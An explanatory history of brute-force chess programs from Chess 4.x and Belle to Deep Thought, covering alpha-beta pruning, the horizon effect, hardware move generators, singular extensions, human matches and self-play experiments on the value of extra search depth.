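# Brute-force computer chess from Chess 4.x and Belle to Deep Thought

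## From selective to full-width search: Chess 4.x, to 1979

The mathematician Claude Shannon laid out the basic design of a chess program in a 1950 paper, and the first programs to play complete games appeared late in that decade. Most programs of the 1960s tried to pick out a few sensible moves and study only those, roughly as human players seem to. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the leading American program at Northwestern University, abandoned this approach. Their new version, Chess 4.0, examined every legal move to a fixed depth. Programmers call this method full-width search, or more loosely brute force, and within six years it took the program from the level of a middling tournament player to that of an expert.

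### How a program looks ahead

A ply is one move by one player, so a white move and the black reply make two plies. To choose a move, a program builds a tree by listing the legal moves in the position, then the replies to each, then the answers to those replies. The tree grows very fast because each position has about 35 legal moves on average, according to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991). The arithmetic below uses 38, another common figure.

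No program can follow such a tree to the end of the game, so programs stop at a set depth and apply an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. The formula counts material first (a queen outweighs a rook, a rook outweighs a bishop) and then adds smaller amounts for factors such as mobility, pawn structure and king safety. A procedure called minimax carries these scores back up the tree. Each position takes the highest score among its successors if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. The score at the top is what White can get if both sides play the best moves according to the formula.

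Shannon distinguished two ways of searching the game tree. Type A programs use full-width search, which examines every legal move down to a set depth, while Type B programs use selective search, which examines only the moves that meet some rule for plausibility.

Programs that enter human tournaments earn ratings on the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76%. On the US Chess Federation (USCF) scale, Class C runs from 1400 to 1599, Class B starts at 1600, Class A at 1800, expert at 2000 and master at 2200. A player at 2500 can reasonably hope to become a grandmaster.

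### Alpha-beta pruning

Even a Type A program can skip most of the tree without changing its answer. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) illustrates this with a tree three plies deep, with two moves at each position and eight end positions. The scores below are from White's side.

| White's first move | Black's reply | Scores after White's two possible second moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 |
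| A | A2 | 6, 1 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 |

The program starts with move A. If Black replies A1, White's best score is 5. If Black replies A2, the first score the program finds is 6, so White would get at least 6. Black will therefore prefer A1, and the program can skip the last score in that row, whatever it is. Move A is worth 5. Move B leads to 9 after one reply and 3 after the other. Black would choose the reply that leads to 3, so White plays A. The program has scored seven positions instead of eight.

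The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had searched B2 before B1, it would have found that B is worth at most 3, less than the 5 White could already secure, and it could have skipped B1, leaving five positions. The method is called alpha-beta pruning after the two bounds it keeps during the search. Alpha is the score White can already secure, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to.

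Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 how small the tree can get. With *b* moves at every position, a depth of *d* plies, and the best move always first, the number of end positions is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round *d*/2 up and down. For the small tree this gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. For chess, with 38 moves and six plies, the full tree has 38^6 end positions, about 3.0 billion, and the pruned one has 2 × 38^3 − 1 = 109,743. Roughly speaking, perfect pruning doubles the depth that a given amount of work will buy.

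Real programs search more positions than the formula predicts, because it assumes that the best move is always searched first. A program can't identify that move in advance, so it has to order moves by estimate. Each bad estimate adds positions that better ordering would have cut off, so a good deal of the work on Chess 4.x went into improving move ordering.

### Why selective search came first, and how it failed

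Type A (full-width) search seemed impractical to most programmers in the 1960s because it had to examine so many lines. With 38 moves at each position, a five-ply search has 79 million lines before pruning. Keeping only ten moves at each position reduces that to 100,000. In *Forty years ago*, the forum contributor sje gives two motives for selective search: saving time and imitating human thought. Strong players don't consider 38 moves at every turn.

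The best-known program of the period was Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt and colleagues at MIT described in 1967. It ranked the moves at each position and searched only the best few, with fewer at greater depths. It was the first program to attract wide attention by playing in human tournaments, where it reached Class C. Northwestern's Chess 3.6 worked similarly. Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes Slate and Atkin's explanation that the evaluation function that scored positions at the end of the search also picked the "best-n" moves to study.

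Choosing which moves to search differs from scoring the end of a line because it requires guessing what a move may lead to, not just measuring what is on the board. A knight sacrifice that forces mate three moves later first leaves its player a knight down, so a formula based on material ranks it near the bottom and the program discards it before the search can find the mate. Searching deeper doesn't help, because the program searches only the remaining moves. Even a selection rule that keeps the right move nineteen times out of twenty will discard it about twice in a forty-move game, counting only the choices at the top of the tree. In his 1986 review, Marsland calls this sort of pruning "error prone and dangerous" and attractive only because it shrinks the tree so much.

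### Berliner's diagnosis

Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, thought chess programs had a more basic problem than how they chose which moves to search. In his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Chess as Problem Solving*, Berliner (1974) pointed out that programs had made almost no gain in strength on the human scale between 1968 and 1973, and that none had held a stable rating above Class C. He took this as a sign that the prevailing model, any tree search that stops at a maximum depth and scores the positions it finds there, was near its limits. The criticism applied to full-width programs as much as selective ones.

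The worst flaw, on this account, was one that Berliner named the horizon effect. A program cannot take account of anything it fails to detect at the point where it stops searching and scores the position. In the simplest case, a one-ply search ends after White's queen takes a defended rook. The material count puts White a rook ahead because the recapture lies one ply beyond the search. Quiescence search fixes this problem by continuing through the captures at the end of the main search until neither side gains by another one, and only then using the score.

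One of Berliner's positions shows a problem that quiescence search does not fix. A black pawn attacks White's bishop, and if the bishop retreats, Black traps it by pushing another pawn. A three-ply search finds this and tries other moves. One is a pawn thrust that attacks a black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop, which completes the three plies. The quiescence search examines the captures that follow, none of which wins the bishop, so the program concludes that giving up a pawn has saved it. But the push that traps the bishop is not a capture, and Black can still play it next move. By then White is a pawn down, and the search, now two plies further on, finds another way to delay the loss, perhaps by giving a rook for a bishop. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, going from a position well ahead to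 a hopeless one.

Greenblatt and the Northwestern group already had a partial remedy. They extended the most promising line by another two plies to check that it held up. This catches threats that take one move but misses slower ones. Deepening the whole search only moves the horizon. In a position from Marsland's review, even an eight-ply search may give away four pawns, one after another, to "save" a queen that is lost in any case.

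Berliner also made a serious argument against brute force based on search depth. In his experience, a master must look 14 or more plies ahead at least once a game, and the programs of 1974 managed about five. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, a 14-ply search would have to examine about 229 billion end positions. At 3,600 positions a second, the speed the Northwestern program reached later in the decade, a single move would take two years. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, used descriptions of threats and their causes to cut the tree to between 1.5 and 3 branches per position, and regularly searched ten or more plies deep. It solved some tactical problems that no rival program could, but missed others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved. Berliner admitted that it did not play a good complete game.

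Berliner's diagnosis of the horizon effect has lasted. His inference from five years without progress was weaker, because it rested only on how this kind of search had performed on the computers used until then. He later adopted fast full-width search himself, with the machine HiTech.

### The 1973 rewrite

Slate and Atkin won three American computer championships in a row without losing a game, then replaced their program with Chess 4.0, which dropped selective search. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Peter W. Frey*, they began considering the change after a suggestion from Frey, a colleague at Northwestern who favoured Type A programs. One advantage of searching every move is that the program needs no routine for judging which moves are plausible, so it saves the time that routine took at every position and avoids the errors it introduced.

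Other programs had used full-width search before Chess 4.0. At Carnegie Mellon, James Gillogly had written Tech, a full-width program with a deliberately simple evaluation, to measure what computing speed alone could do. Programmers usually count the Soviet program Kaissa as another early full-width, or Type A, searcher. Chess 4.0 combined full-width search with a much richer evaluation than Tech's and several techniques that brought alpha-beta closer to its best case.

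### One move in Chess 4.5

Once Chess 4.5, the version of 1975 to 1977, ran out of stored opening moves, it chose its moves by iterative deepening. It searched every legal move to a depth of one ply and ranked the results, then started again and searched to two plies, then three, and so on until time ran out. The shallower searches can save more work than they add. In the best case, the searches to depths one through five examine 60,796 end positions in total, compared with 109,743 for the sixth alone, and they supply the guesses about move order that keep the sixth search near 109,743 rather than three billion. They also guarantee that the program always has a move ready.

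Before each round, the program sets its alpha and beta bounds a few pawns apart, centred on the score from the previous round. Narrow bounds cut off more lines. If the true score lies outside them, usually because one side is winning or losing material, the program has to repeat the search with wider bounds.

At each position in the tree, the program first consults the transposition table. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. For example, White can play e4 and then d4, or d4 and then e4, and reach the same board if Black's reply is the same. The table stores positions already searched, with their scores, the depth of the search and the best move found. If the stored search was deep enough, the program uses its score instead of searching the position again. If it was too shallow, the stored best move is still an excellent one to try first. Mac Hack had used a similar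 table years earlier.

The remaining moves also need an order. Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess 0.5* describes a teaching program, built on the same ideas, that Atkin and Frey published in 1978. The program tries captures first, starting with the most valuable piece it can take, then killer moves, then everything else. Killer moves are those that have just refuted another line at the same depth. For example, if Black has a knight check that wins the queen, the check will refute most white moves that ignore the threat, so it is worth trying early in reply to every white move. The program skips a move only when alpha-beta has shown that it cannot affect the result, not because the move looks bad.

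At the last ply, the quiescence search plays out the captures, the evaluation function scores the resulting position, and minimax passes the score back up the tree. For Chess 4.6, in 1977, Slate and Atkin added more checking moves to the quiescence search and weighted king safety more heavily. They also had the program use the opponent's turn to work on a reply to the move it predicted.

In a tournament game in February 1977, the program averaged 96 seconds a move. *Appendix to the second edition* (Slate and Frey, 1983) gives a speed of about 3,600 positions a second for the later Chess 4.7 on the same model of computer. At that speed, the program would have examined roughly 350,000 positions per move, about three times the theoretical minimum for a six-ply search and a sixth of the minimum for seven plies. Six plies was in fact a typical depth. In one complicated position in December 1978,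 Chess 4.7 searched for 888 seconds and still had to stop before completing its eight-ply search.

### Results and hardware, 1973 to 1977

At the end of 1974, there was still little reason to prefer full-width search to selective search. Chess 4.0, running on a Control Data 6400 at Northwestern, kept its American title in 1973. It was the favourite at the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974, but lost to Chaos, a selective program. Kaissa won the title and drew an exhibition game with Chess 4.0. Later that year, the Canadian program Ribbit beat Chess 4.2 for the American championship (Wall, 2020, *CHESS x.x Chess Program*).

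Better evidence came in July 1976, when the program entered the Class B section of the Paul Masson tournament in California. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5* that it beat all five of its human opponents, who were rated from 1693 to 1784. Slate and Atkin had rated it at about Class C, and the result surprised them more than anyone. One player called it the "strongest 1572 player that he had ever seen." By the Elo formula, a true 1572 player would beat all five opponents about once in 650 attempts, so the old estimate was surely too low.

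The program was the same version that had played in 1975, moved to a more powerful machine in Control Data's Cyber 170 series. Before 1976 this version had met no human opponent except David Levy, so there was no earlier tournament score to compare. This makes the event an imperfect test of whether faster hardware improves play, which is how Frey presented it.

By February 1977 the program had moved again, to the faster Cyber 176, and it won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong Class A players. In August, as Chess 4.6, it won all four of its games at the second world computer championship in Toronto and then beat Kaissa in a demonstration game. A month later, playing at about seven seconds a move, it beat the grandmaster Michael Stean in a blitz game in London. Frey (1983), in *Second Appendix CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6*, suggests that full-width programs may be stronger relative to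 people at fast chess than at the normal pace. This fits the method, because people short of time overlook tactics, while a program with a twentieth of its usual time loses a ply or two but still checks every move within the depth it reaches.

### Levy's bet

Programs faced a harder test in tournament chess against a strong human who knew how they worked. David Levy, a Scottish champion and soon afterwards an international master (the title below grandmaster), had been waiting for such a test since 1968. That August, at a party in Edinburgh, he beat the artificial-intelligence pioneer John McCarthy in a casual game. McCarthy answered that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, offered to bet £500 against it. In Newborn's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls that the stake grew to £1,250 as other researchers joined in, including Donald Michie,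 who took half of McCarthy's side on the spot and later doubled his share.

Levy won a single game against Chess 4.5 in April 1977. The deciding match, scheduled for six games, took place in Toronto in August and September 1978, with Levy in a soundproof booth and Chess 4.7 running on a Cyber 176 in Minnesota. According to the account he wrote that autumn (Levy 1978), he underestimated a piece sacrifice in the first game and stood much worse, but the program failed to win an ending in which it was three pawns ahead, and the game was drawn. Levy won the next two by "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully". He exploited the horizon effect by making slow moves whose purpose lay well beyond the program's search depth. He checked each move for short tactical tricks and waited for the program to weaken its own position.

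Levy needed only half a point more when he tried to out-calculate the machine in a sharp opening in the fourth game, and he lost. He returned to his waiting strategy and won the fifth. The final score was 3½–1½, not the 4½–1½ given in some later accounts, because the match ended without a sixth game.

Levy's score of 3½ out of five suggests a gap of about 150 points on the Elo scale. He thought this overrated the program, since he had lost the fourth game in an experiment he could risk. Without that game he scored 3½ out of four, which suggests a gap nearer 340. Levy put his own strength at about 2510 on the USCF scale, so the larger gap places Chess 4.7 around 2170, a strong expert. Four or five games are too few to determine a rating to within a hundred points, but these agree with the tournament results.

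McCarthy paid up with a friendly letter. He wrote that he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him and was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force. Chess 4.9, the last version, was playing at expert level in 1979 and won the North American computer championship that October, taking the title back from Belle. Belle, a machine with purpose-built chess circuits, had beaten Chess 4.7 the year before while examining about 5,000 positions a second.

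## Machines built for speed: Belle, Cray Blitz, HiTech and Deep Thought

Northwestern's program got faster whenever it moved to a larger computer, and its successors relied even more on hardware for speed. Cray Blitz ran on Cray supercomputers, while Belle, HiTech and Deep Thought used circuits built only to play chess. The search changed much less than the hardware. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Thought's main chip, describes modern chess machines as "clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another".

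### Belle

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, began writing the chess program that became Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1972. Running only as software, it examined about 200 positions a second. In 1976 his colleague Joe Condon built a circuit to generate the moves. It scanned the board for a friendly piece, tried that piece's possible moves one by one, and passed the playable ones back to the software. By 1978 Belle also had circuits for the evaluation function and the transposition table. It now examined 5,000 positions a second and won all four of its games at that year's North American championship.

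The 1980 machine replaced the square-by-square scan with 64 similar circuits, one for each square of the board, all working at once. Its speed rose 32-fold, to about 160,000 positions a second. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) states that each extra ply multiplies the work by about six with alpha-beta pruning. The faster speed was therefore worth almost two plies. At three minutes a move, Belle could examine about 29 million positions, roughly seven times the theoretical minimum for an eight-ply search.

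Hsu later used the same basic method of move generation in his own chips. In his description, each square's circuit stores the piece standing there, if any, and contains a transmitter and a receiver. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sends signals in the directions it attacks. Empty squares pass on the signals of bishops, rooks and queens, and occupied squares block them. Each square that receives a signal then outputs a priority. An enemy queen has the highest, followed by a rook, bishop, knight and pawn, with empty squares last. A network linking the 64 circuits selects the square with the highest priority and breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the squares.

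The machine next looks for the least valuable piece that can make the capture. The chosen square sends signals back along every path that any kind of piece could take to reach it. A piece of the side to move responds if the signal matches the way it moves, and this time a pawn has the highest priority. The capturing piece's square and the chosen square make up a move.

Suppose White has a pawn on e4, a knight on c3 and a rook on d1, while Black has a queen on d5 and a rook on a4. Leaving out the other pieces, the circuits produce White's moves in this order:

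| Move | Piece captured | Capturing piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queen on d5 | Pawn |
| 2 | Queen on d5 | Knight |
| 3 | Queen on d5 | Rook |
| 4 | Rook on a4 | Knight |
| 5 onwards | None | Moves to empty squares |

Belle kept two bits for each square so that it would not try the same capture twice. One bit switched off capturing pieces it had already tried against the current target, and the other switched off targets it had finished with.

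This order suits alpha-beta, which needs only one good reply to refute a bad move. Capturing the most valuable piece with the least valuable attacker is often that reply, and the machine can then drop the position without generating any more moves. Software would waste a great deal of time working out every attack on the board to generate a single move, but Belle's 64 circuits did this simultaneously, so it took no extra time.

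Move generation filled three of Belle's circuit boards and evaluation another four. The evaluation boards included 64 more circuits for working out which side controlled each square, and others for pawn structure. Belle also saved time, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), by computing a quick approximate score first and the full score only when the approximation was not decisive. The alpha-beta search ran in microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, which controlled the boards and a one-megabyte transposition table. A small general-purpose computer supervised the whole machine. *Belle Chess Hardware* (Condon and Thompson, 1988) attributes Belle's advantage to its speed alone.

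At the 1980 world computer championship in Linz, Belle and the selective program Chaos each scored 3½ points from four games. Belle won the play-off in 41 moves, announcing a forced mate eight moves before the end. Marsland's *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990) calls the win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge. However, the play-off was a single game between two programs that differed in many ways.

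Belle's results against people are firmer evidence. It scored 8½ out of 12 at the 1983 US Open, and later that year the US Chess Federation made it the first computer with the title of master, with a rating of about 2250. This earned Thompson and Condon $5,000, the smallest of three prizes that Edward Fredkin, a professor at MIT, had endowed. The others were $10,000 for a program that performed at 2500 and $100,000 for one that reached the level of world champion.

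### Cray Blitz

Robert Hyatt started the program Blitz as an undergraduate in 1968 and later developed it with Albert Gower and Harry Nelson. It began as a selective program, but according to Marsland, the time saved by skipping moves was often not worth the risk. The supercomputer manufacturer Cray Research began to sponsor the program around 1980. On a Cray, the program could search every legal move and still use a slow, detailed evaluation function.

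Cray Blitz's new hardware did not bring immediate success, and the program lost to Belle at the 1982 North American championship. Belle cost $17,000, while Cray Blitz ran on a $10 million computer, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Circuits that do only one job can be far cheaper for the same speed, but a program on a general-purpose computer is much easier to change. In 1983, Cray Blitz won the world championship in New York, and Belle, the favourite, finished sixth.

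David Levy, who had beaten Chess 4.7 in 1978, played Cray Blitz in 1984 and won all four games. Hsu considers the two comparable in strength and attributes the score to gaps in the program's chess knowledge, which a prepared opponent could exploit repeatedly. Between equal players, the chance of a given player winning 4–0 is at most one in sixteen. The program's rating, earned against opponents who played normal chess, was therefore a poor guide to its results against Levy.

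By 1986 Cray Blitz was examining about 100,000 positions a second. At that year's world championship in Cologne, it beat HiTech in the last round after getting the worse position. Four programs tied for first place, and Cray Blitz kept its title on the tiebreak.

### HiTech

HiTech came from Carnegie Mellon University, where Carl Ebeling designed the hardware and Hans Berliner led the project. Its move generator had 64 chips, one per square. Each chip computed which pieces could move to its square, and the chips then compared priorities to find the move to search next. HiTech examined about 120,000 positions a second, slightly fewer than Belle.

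HiTech differed from Belle mainly in its evaluation. It had special circuits for recognising patterns, such as particular arrangements of pawns or of pieces around a king. Before each search, a program on the host computer examined the position, selected the patterns likely to matter and loaded them into the circuits as tables. The circuits then checked for these patterns throughout the search, at full speed. Adding knowledge to a program on an ordinary computer slows its search. HiTech mostly avoided this slowdown, as long as its designers could express the knowledge as a pattern that fitted the hardware. However, the program chose the tables for the position at the start of the search, and they might not suit the position at the end of a long line.

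HiTech won the 1985 North American championship, and between September 1985 and July 1988 it rose from the top 2% of American tournament players to the top 0.5% on the same hardware. It was the first computer rated above 2400, the level of senior master, and in 1988 it won the Pennsylvania state championship with 4½ points out of five. Belle, which ran at a similar speed, had reached about 2250. The gap of 150 points or more suggests how much a machine could gain from better software and chess knowledge without running faster, but it doesn't isolate their effect because Berliner's team also improved how HiTech managed its search.

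### A chess move generator on one chip

In June 1985 Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon outside Berliner's group, concluded that he could fit a whole move generator on a single chip. He started from Belle's design and looked for ways to shrink it. To record which moves had already been tried, Belle stored two bits per square for every level of the search. Hsu's circuit saved space by recalculating those bits from the last move searched, which is possible because the moves always come out in the same order. On a chip, the recalculation took less space than the storage and almost no extra time, although a programmer would avoid repeating it in software.

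The finished chip had 35,925 transistors and could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as HiTech's 64 chips together. This figure measures only move generation, because the chip did not search or evaluate positions. When Thomas Anantharaman, another student, connected it to a simple chess program he had written, the combination examined 50,000 positions a second.

Hsu and Anantharaman decided to enter the 1986 North American championship, seven weeks away, and recruited Murray Campbell and Andreas Nowatzyk. They needed a search engine, a set of circuits that could run the search around the chip without waiting for the host workstation. To finish in time, Hsu left castling and the rule that lets a player claim a draw when a position occurs three times out of the engine. The host searched the first few plies with the full rules, then passed the resulting positions to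 the engine to search further.

This split slows the search only slightly because most positions in a search tree are near the end. If the engine searches the last four plies of a tree that grows sixfold with each ply, the host handles fewer than one position in a thousand. The students called the machine ChipTest and built it from spare parts worth at most about $1,000. It still had bugs when the championship began, and it scored 50%.

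### Singular extensions

At the same event, Hsu noticed a game in which the programs Bebe and Lachex played a long sequence of moves with only one good choice at each turn. Neither program's search showed that Bebe was losing until the sequence was nearly over, so Lachex had won by luck. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions*, Bebe's author, Tony Scherzer, said afterwards that selective pruning was dead and that selective extensions had replaced it. Hsu took up the idea of searching further where a player has only one good move.

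As an example of the method, suppose the normal depth is eight plies and Black has a trapped bishop under attack at one point in the tree. The numbers here are only illustrative.

The program first finds that one retreat keeps the game level, a score of 0. It then searches Black's other moves less deeply, only to check whether any scores better than −1.5 pawns from Black's side. If one does, Black has a real choice and the search continues as usual. If none does, the retreat is a singular move, and the program searches it again one ply deeper. White attacks the bishop again, Black again has only one good square for it, and the same test adds another ply. After three such retreats, the search along this line reaches eleven plies instead of eight, deep enough to find that the bishop has no good square left.

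An ordinary eight-ply search would have stopped while the bishop still looked safe, and a quiescence search limited to captures would not have corrected this horizon error. Singular extensions also avoid the main danger of the old selective programs, because they deepen some lines without removing any legal move from the normal search.

The test adds a lot of work in some positions. Alpha-beta normally stops when it finds a move that refutes the opponent's last one, but the program has to examine the alternatives to learn whether the refutation is the only one. The smaller depth limits this extra work. Anantharaman later cited a proof by Günther Schrüfer that gives a theoretical reason for doing it. In a simplified game whose end positions are all wins or losses, full-width search can get worse with depth if too many positions depend on a single move. To rule this out, the share of such positions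 away from the main line must be below 1 in *B*, where *B* is the number of moves available. With 36 moves, that is less than 3%.

In 1987 ChipTest, now examining 400,000 to 500,000 positions a second, won every game at the North American championship, including one against Cray Blitz. Hsu and colleagues wrote, "Thus ended the reign of pure brute force," and added that almost all the top programs of 1990 used some selective search. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu (1988) likewise argued that singular extensions had contributed more to the title than speed had. The championship alone can't show which mattered more, because ChipTest was also at least four times as fast as Cray Blitz. The designers' claim is also limited to "pure" brute force, since ChipTest still used a fast full-width search and added the extensions to it.

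### Deep Thought and its evaluation

The students' next machine, Deep Thought, began with about $5,000 from Hsu's adviser. Its basic version fit on one circuit board with some 250 chips, including two chess processors. The processors were hardly faster than ChipTest's, but better control made the search about 30% more efficient. From August 1988 the machine examined about 750,000 positions a second.

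Deep Thought had much more evaluation hardware than ChipTest. Separate parts scored the placement of pieces, pawn structure, passed pawns (those that no enemy pawn can stop from advancing), and rooks and pawns on the same file. The software set about 120 weights that determined how much each feature counted. Most programmers chose such weights by hand, but Hsu's team calculated them from 900 games between masters, assuming that good weights would lead the machine to choose the moves the masters had played.

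The obvious way to do this is hill climbing. The program changes one weight, searches every position in the collection to five or six plies, and counts how often its choice matches the master's. If the count rises, it changes the weight further in the same direction. Tuning all the weights this way would have taken years, so the team used hill climbing only for a few difficult ones.

Nowatzyk found a faster method. A position's score is a sum of features, each multiplied by its weight:

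score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here *f*₁ might be the number of rooks on open files and *w*₁ the value of each. The master's move should normally lead to a better position than the moves the master rejected. Nowatzyk assumed a size for this advantage and calculated the weights that predicted it with the smallest average squared error. If masters often chose positions with a rook on an open file over otherwise similar ones, for example, *w*₁ would rise. The calculation adjusted all the weights together and took a few days.

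Hsu and colleagues judged Deep Thought's automatically tuned evaluation about as good as the hand-tuned evaluations of HiTech and Cray Blitz, and worse than those of the best commercial chess computers. The tuning saved a small team much work, but by this account it does not explain why Deep Thought was stronger than its academic rivals, which is more likely due to speed and singular extensions.

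### The first wins over grandmasters

Deep Thought tied for second at a tournament for masters in May 1988, ahead of HiTech and ChipTest. At the US Open in August, it scored 8½ out of 12 despite hardware and software faults, and beat the international master Igor Ivanov. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) rates Ivanov as equal to an average grandmaster.

HiTech, however, was the first of the two to beat a grandmaster. In September 1988 it played a four-game match against Arnold Denker in New York, drawing the first game and winning the other three. Denker was 74 and largely retired, and most experts considered him badly out of form. Even so, he had tied with Deep Thought at the US Open the month before.

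That November, Deep Thought entered the Software Toolworks Championship in Long Beach, California, where the field included the former world champion Mikhail Tal. In the third round it beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Hsu wrote in AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter, that Larsen was the first grandmaster to lose to a computer "in a regular tournament". HiTech therefore has the first match victory over a grandmaster, and Deep Thought has the first win in an ordinary tournament, against an active player much stronger than HiTech's opponent. Neither was a computer's first win over a grandmaster, because Chess 4.6 had beaten Michael Stean at blitz in 1977.

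Deep Thought finished with six wins, a draw and a loss, sharing first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles. Computers were not eligible for prize money, so Miles received the whole $10,000 first prize. Deep Thought's performance rating was 2745 for the event and about 2660 over 25 consecutive games, well above the 2500 required for the second Fredkin prize. Hsu claimed the prize in December 1988, subject to official confirmation of the results, and Marsland dates the award to August 1989.

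A longer record supports a somewhat lower figure. By the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored 50% in ten tournament-pace games against grandmasters and 86% in fourteen against international masters. Its US rating was 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range. A rating based on ten games is accurate only to within about a hundred points either way, but the official rating also included dozens of games against weaker players.

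### Deep Thought against Kasparov

Deep Thought won the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, winning all five of its games, although Marsland notes several programming errors in its play. In October it played two games in New York against Garry Kasparov, the human world champion. The team used an experimental version with six processors, which could examine more than two million positions a second. Kasparov won both games easily.

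Hsu had estimated Kasparov's rating at about 2830 to 2860 on the US scale, some 300 points above Deep Thought's. A player with that lead can expect to score about 85%, so Deep Thought's two losses were no surprise. The machine's play disappointed its designers, who later found defects in the experimental software. The match was therefore a poor test of what the extra processors could add.

A month later Deep Thought lost a game to Mephisto, a commercial program, and had to share the North American title with HiTech. In December it beat David Levy 4-0 in London. Levy had beaten Cray Blitz by the same score five years earlier.

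For a game against the former world champion Anatoly Karpov in February 1990, the team went back to two processors because the larger versions were still unreliable. Deep Thought played well for 50 moves, reached a drawn position and then made a losing mistake. Hsu and colleagues believed that a stable six-processor machine would have searched fast enough to avoid it.

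## How much playing strength speed bought

In 1978 Monroe Newborn made one of the first attempts to work out how much playing strength a program gains from extra speed. He compared the tournament results of several programs with the number of positions each could examine in three minutes, the average time for a move. This led to the rule of thumb that doubling the speed of a full-width program adds 100 rating points.

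Converting the rule into points per ply requires the cost of a ply. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, a program needs log₂ 5.5 = 2.46 doublings of speed to search one ply deeper in the same time. A ply is then worth

100 × log₂ 5.5 ≈ 246 points

and a tenfold increase in speed, which is 3.32 doublings, is worth 332. The result depends only slightly on the assumed cost. With a factor of six, which Regan (2019), in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, also gives, a ply comes to 258 points.

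Belle became 32 times faster in 1980. That is five doublings, so the rule predicts a gain of 500 points. The faster machine earned a rating of about 2250, which would put the 1978 machine at about 1750, in Class B. That seems too low for a machine that beat Chess 4.7, a strong expert. Newborn's data came from programs that searched four to six plies, and the rule seems to overestimate the gain for one that searched eight.

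### Matches between copies of one program

Tournament programs differ in much more than speed, so Ken Thompson removed the other differences by having Belle play itself, with one copy searching deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of this and later experiments. The conversion in the last column below assumes that each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work.

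| Program | Published | Depths (plies) | Games per match | Points per ply | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 | 20 | 246 | 100 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 | 20 | 217 | 88 |
| HiTech | 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 195 | 79 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 4–9 | 16 | 232 | 94 |

In the first experiment, each version of Belle played only the version one ply deeper, 100 games in all. In the second, every version played every other, 300 games in all. Berliner's team did the same with HiTech and Lotech, a copy of HiTech with much of its chess knowledge removed, and played 1,056 games. Lotech gained more from each extra ply, which would make sense if deeper search partly replaces missing knowledge, but matches of 16 games are too short to establish the difference.

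Heinz objected to all these experiments on the same ground. When Belle searching five plies played Belle searching four, the deeper version won 14½–5½, a score of 72.5%. The Elo formula converts a score *p* into a rating difference:

difference = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 72.5% corresponds to a difference of 168 rating points. The standard error of a score over *n* games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 10 percentage points here. The 95% interval therefore runs from 53% to 92%, so the extra ply could have been worth anywhere from about 20 rating points to 426, which is more than two rating classes. According to Heinz, measuring changes in the gain takes at least 1,000 games per match. With a 72.5% score over that many games, the interval would have been 145 to 193 points.

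The formula somewhat overstates the uncertainty because it ignores draws, which make scores less variable. At the draw rates Heinz later measured, the interval would be a fifth to a third narrower. The average over a whole experiment is also more certain than the result of any one match. Treating Belle's first 100 games as a single sample gives a range of about 170 to 350 points per ply. The early experiments therefore show that an extra ply helped a great deal, but not whether the eighth ply helped less than the fourth.

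Results differed on whether the gains shrank as programs searched deeper. Belle's gains in the second experiment seemed to shrink beyond six plies, and so did HiTech's. The Turk, which played 80 games per match in 1997, did slightly better with each extra ply beyond six. Zugzwang gained an average of 109 points per doubling over nine doublings, with no decline in the gains.

### Diminishing returns

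Heinz tried to settle the matter with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. To check that the opening positions were fair, Heinz first had two identical copies play 2,500 games, in which White scored 51.4%. Heinz then ran seven matches of at least 1,050 games each, with one copy searching one ply deeper than the other.

| Depths | Deeper copy's wins | Draws | Losses | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
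| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain fell by half, from 169 points to 84, and the difference between the first two matches and the last four is statistically significant at the 95% level. The data don't establish the exact shape of the decline. A single drop at around eight plies would also fit, though Heinz thought this very unlikely. The deeper copy lost about as often as before, but it won less and drew more. Apparently both copies made fewer losing mistakes, so the deeper one had fewer to exploit.

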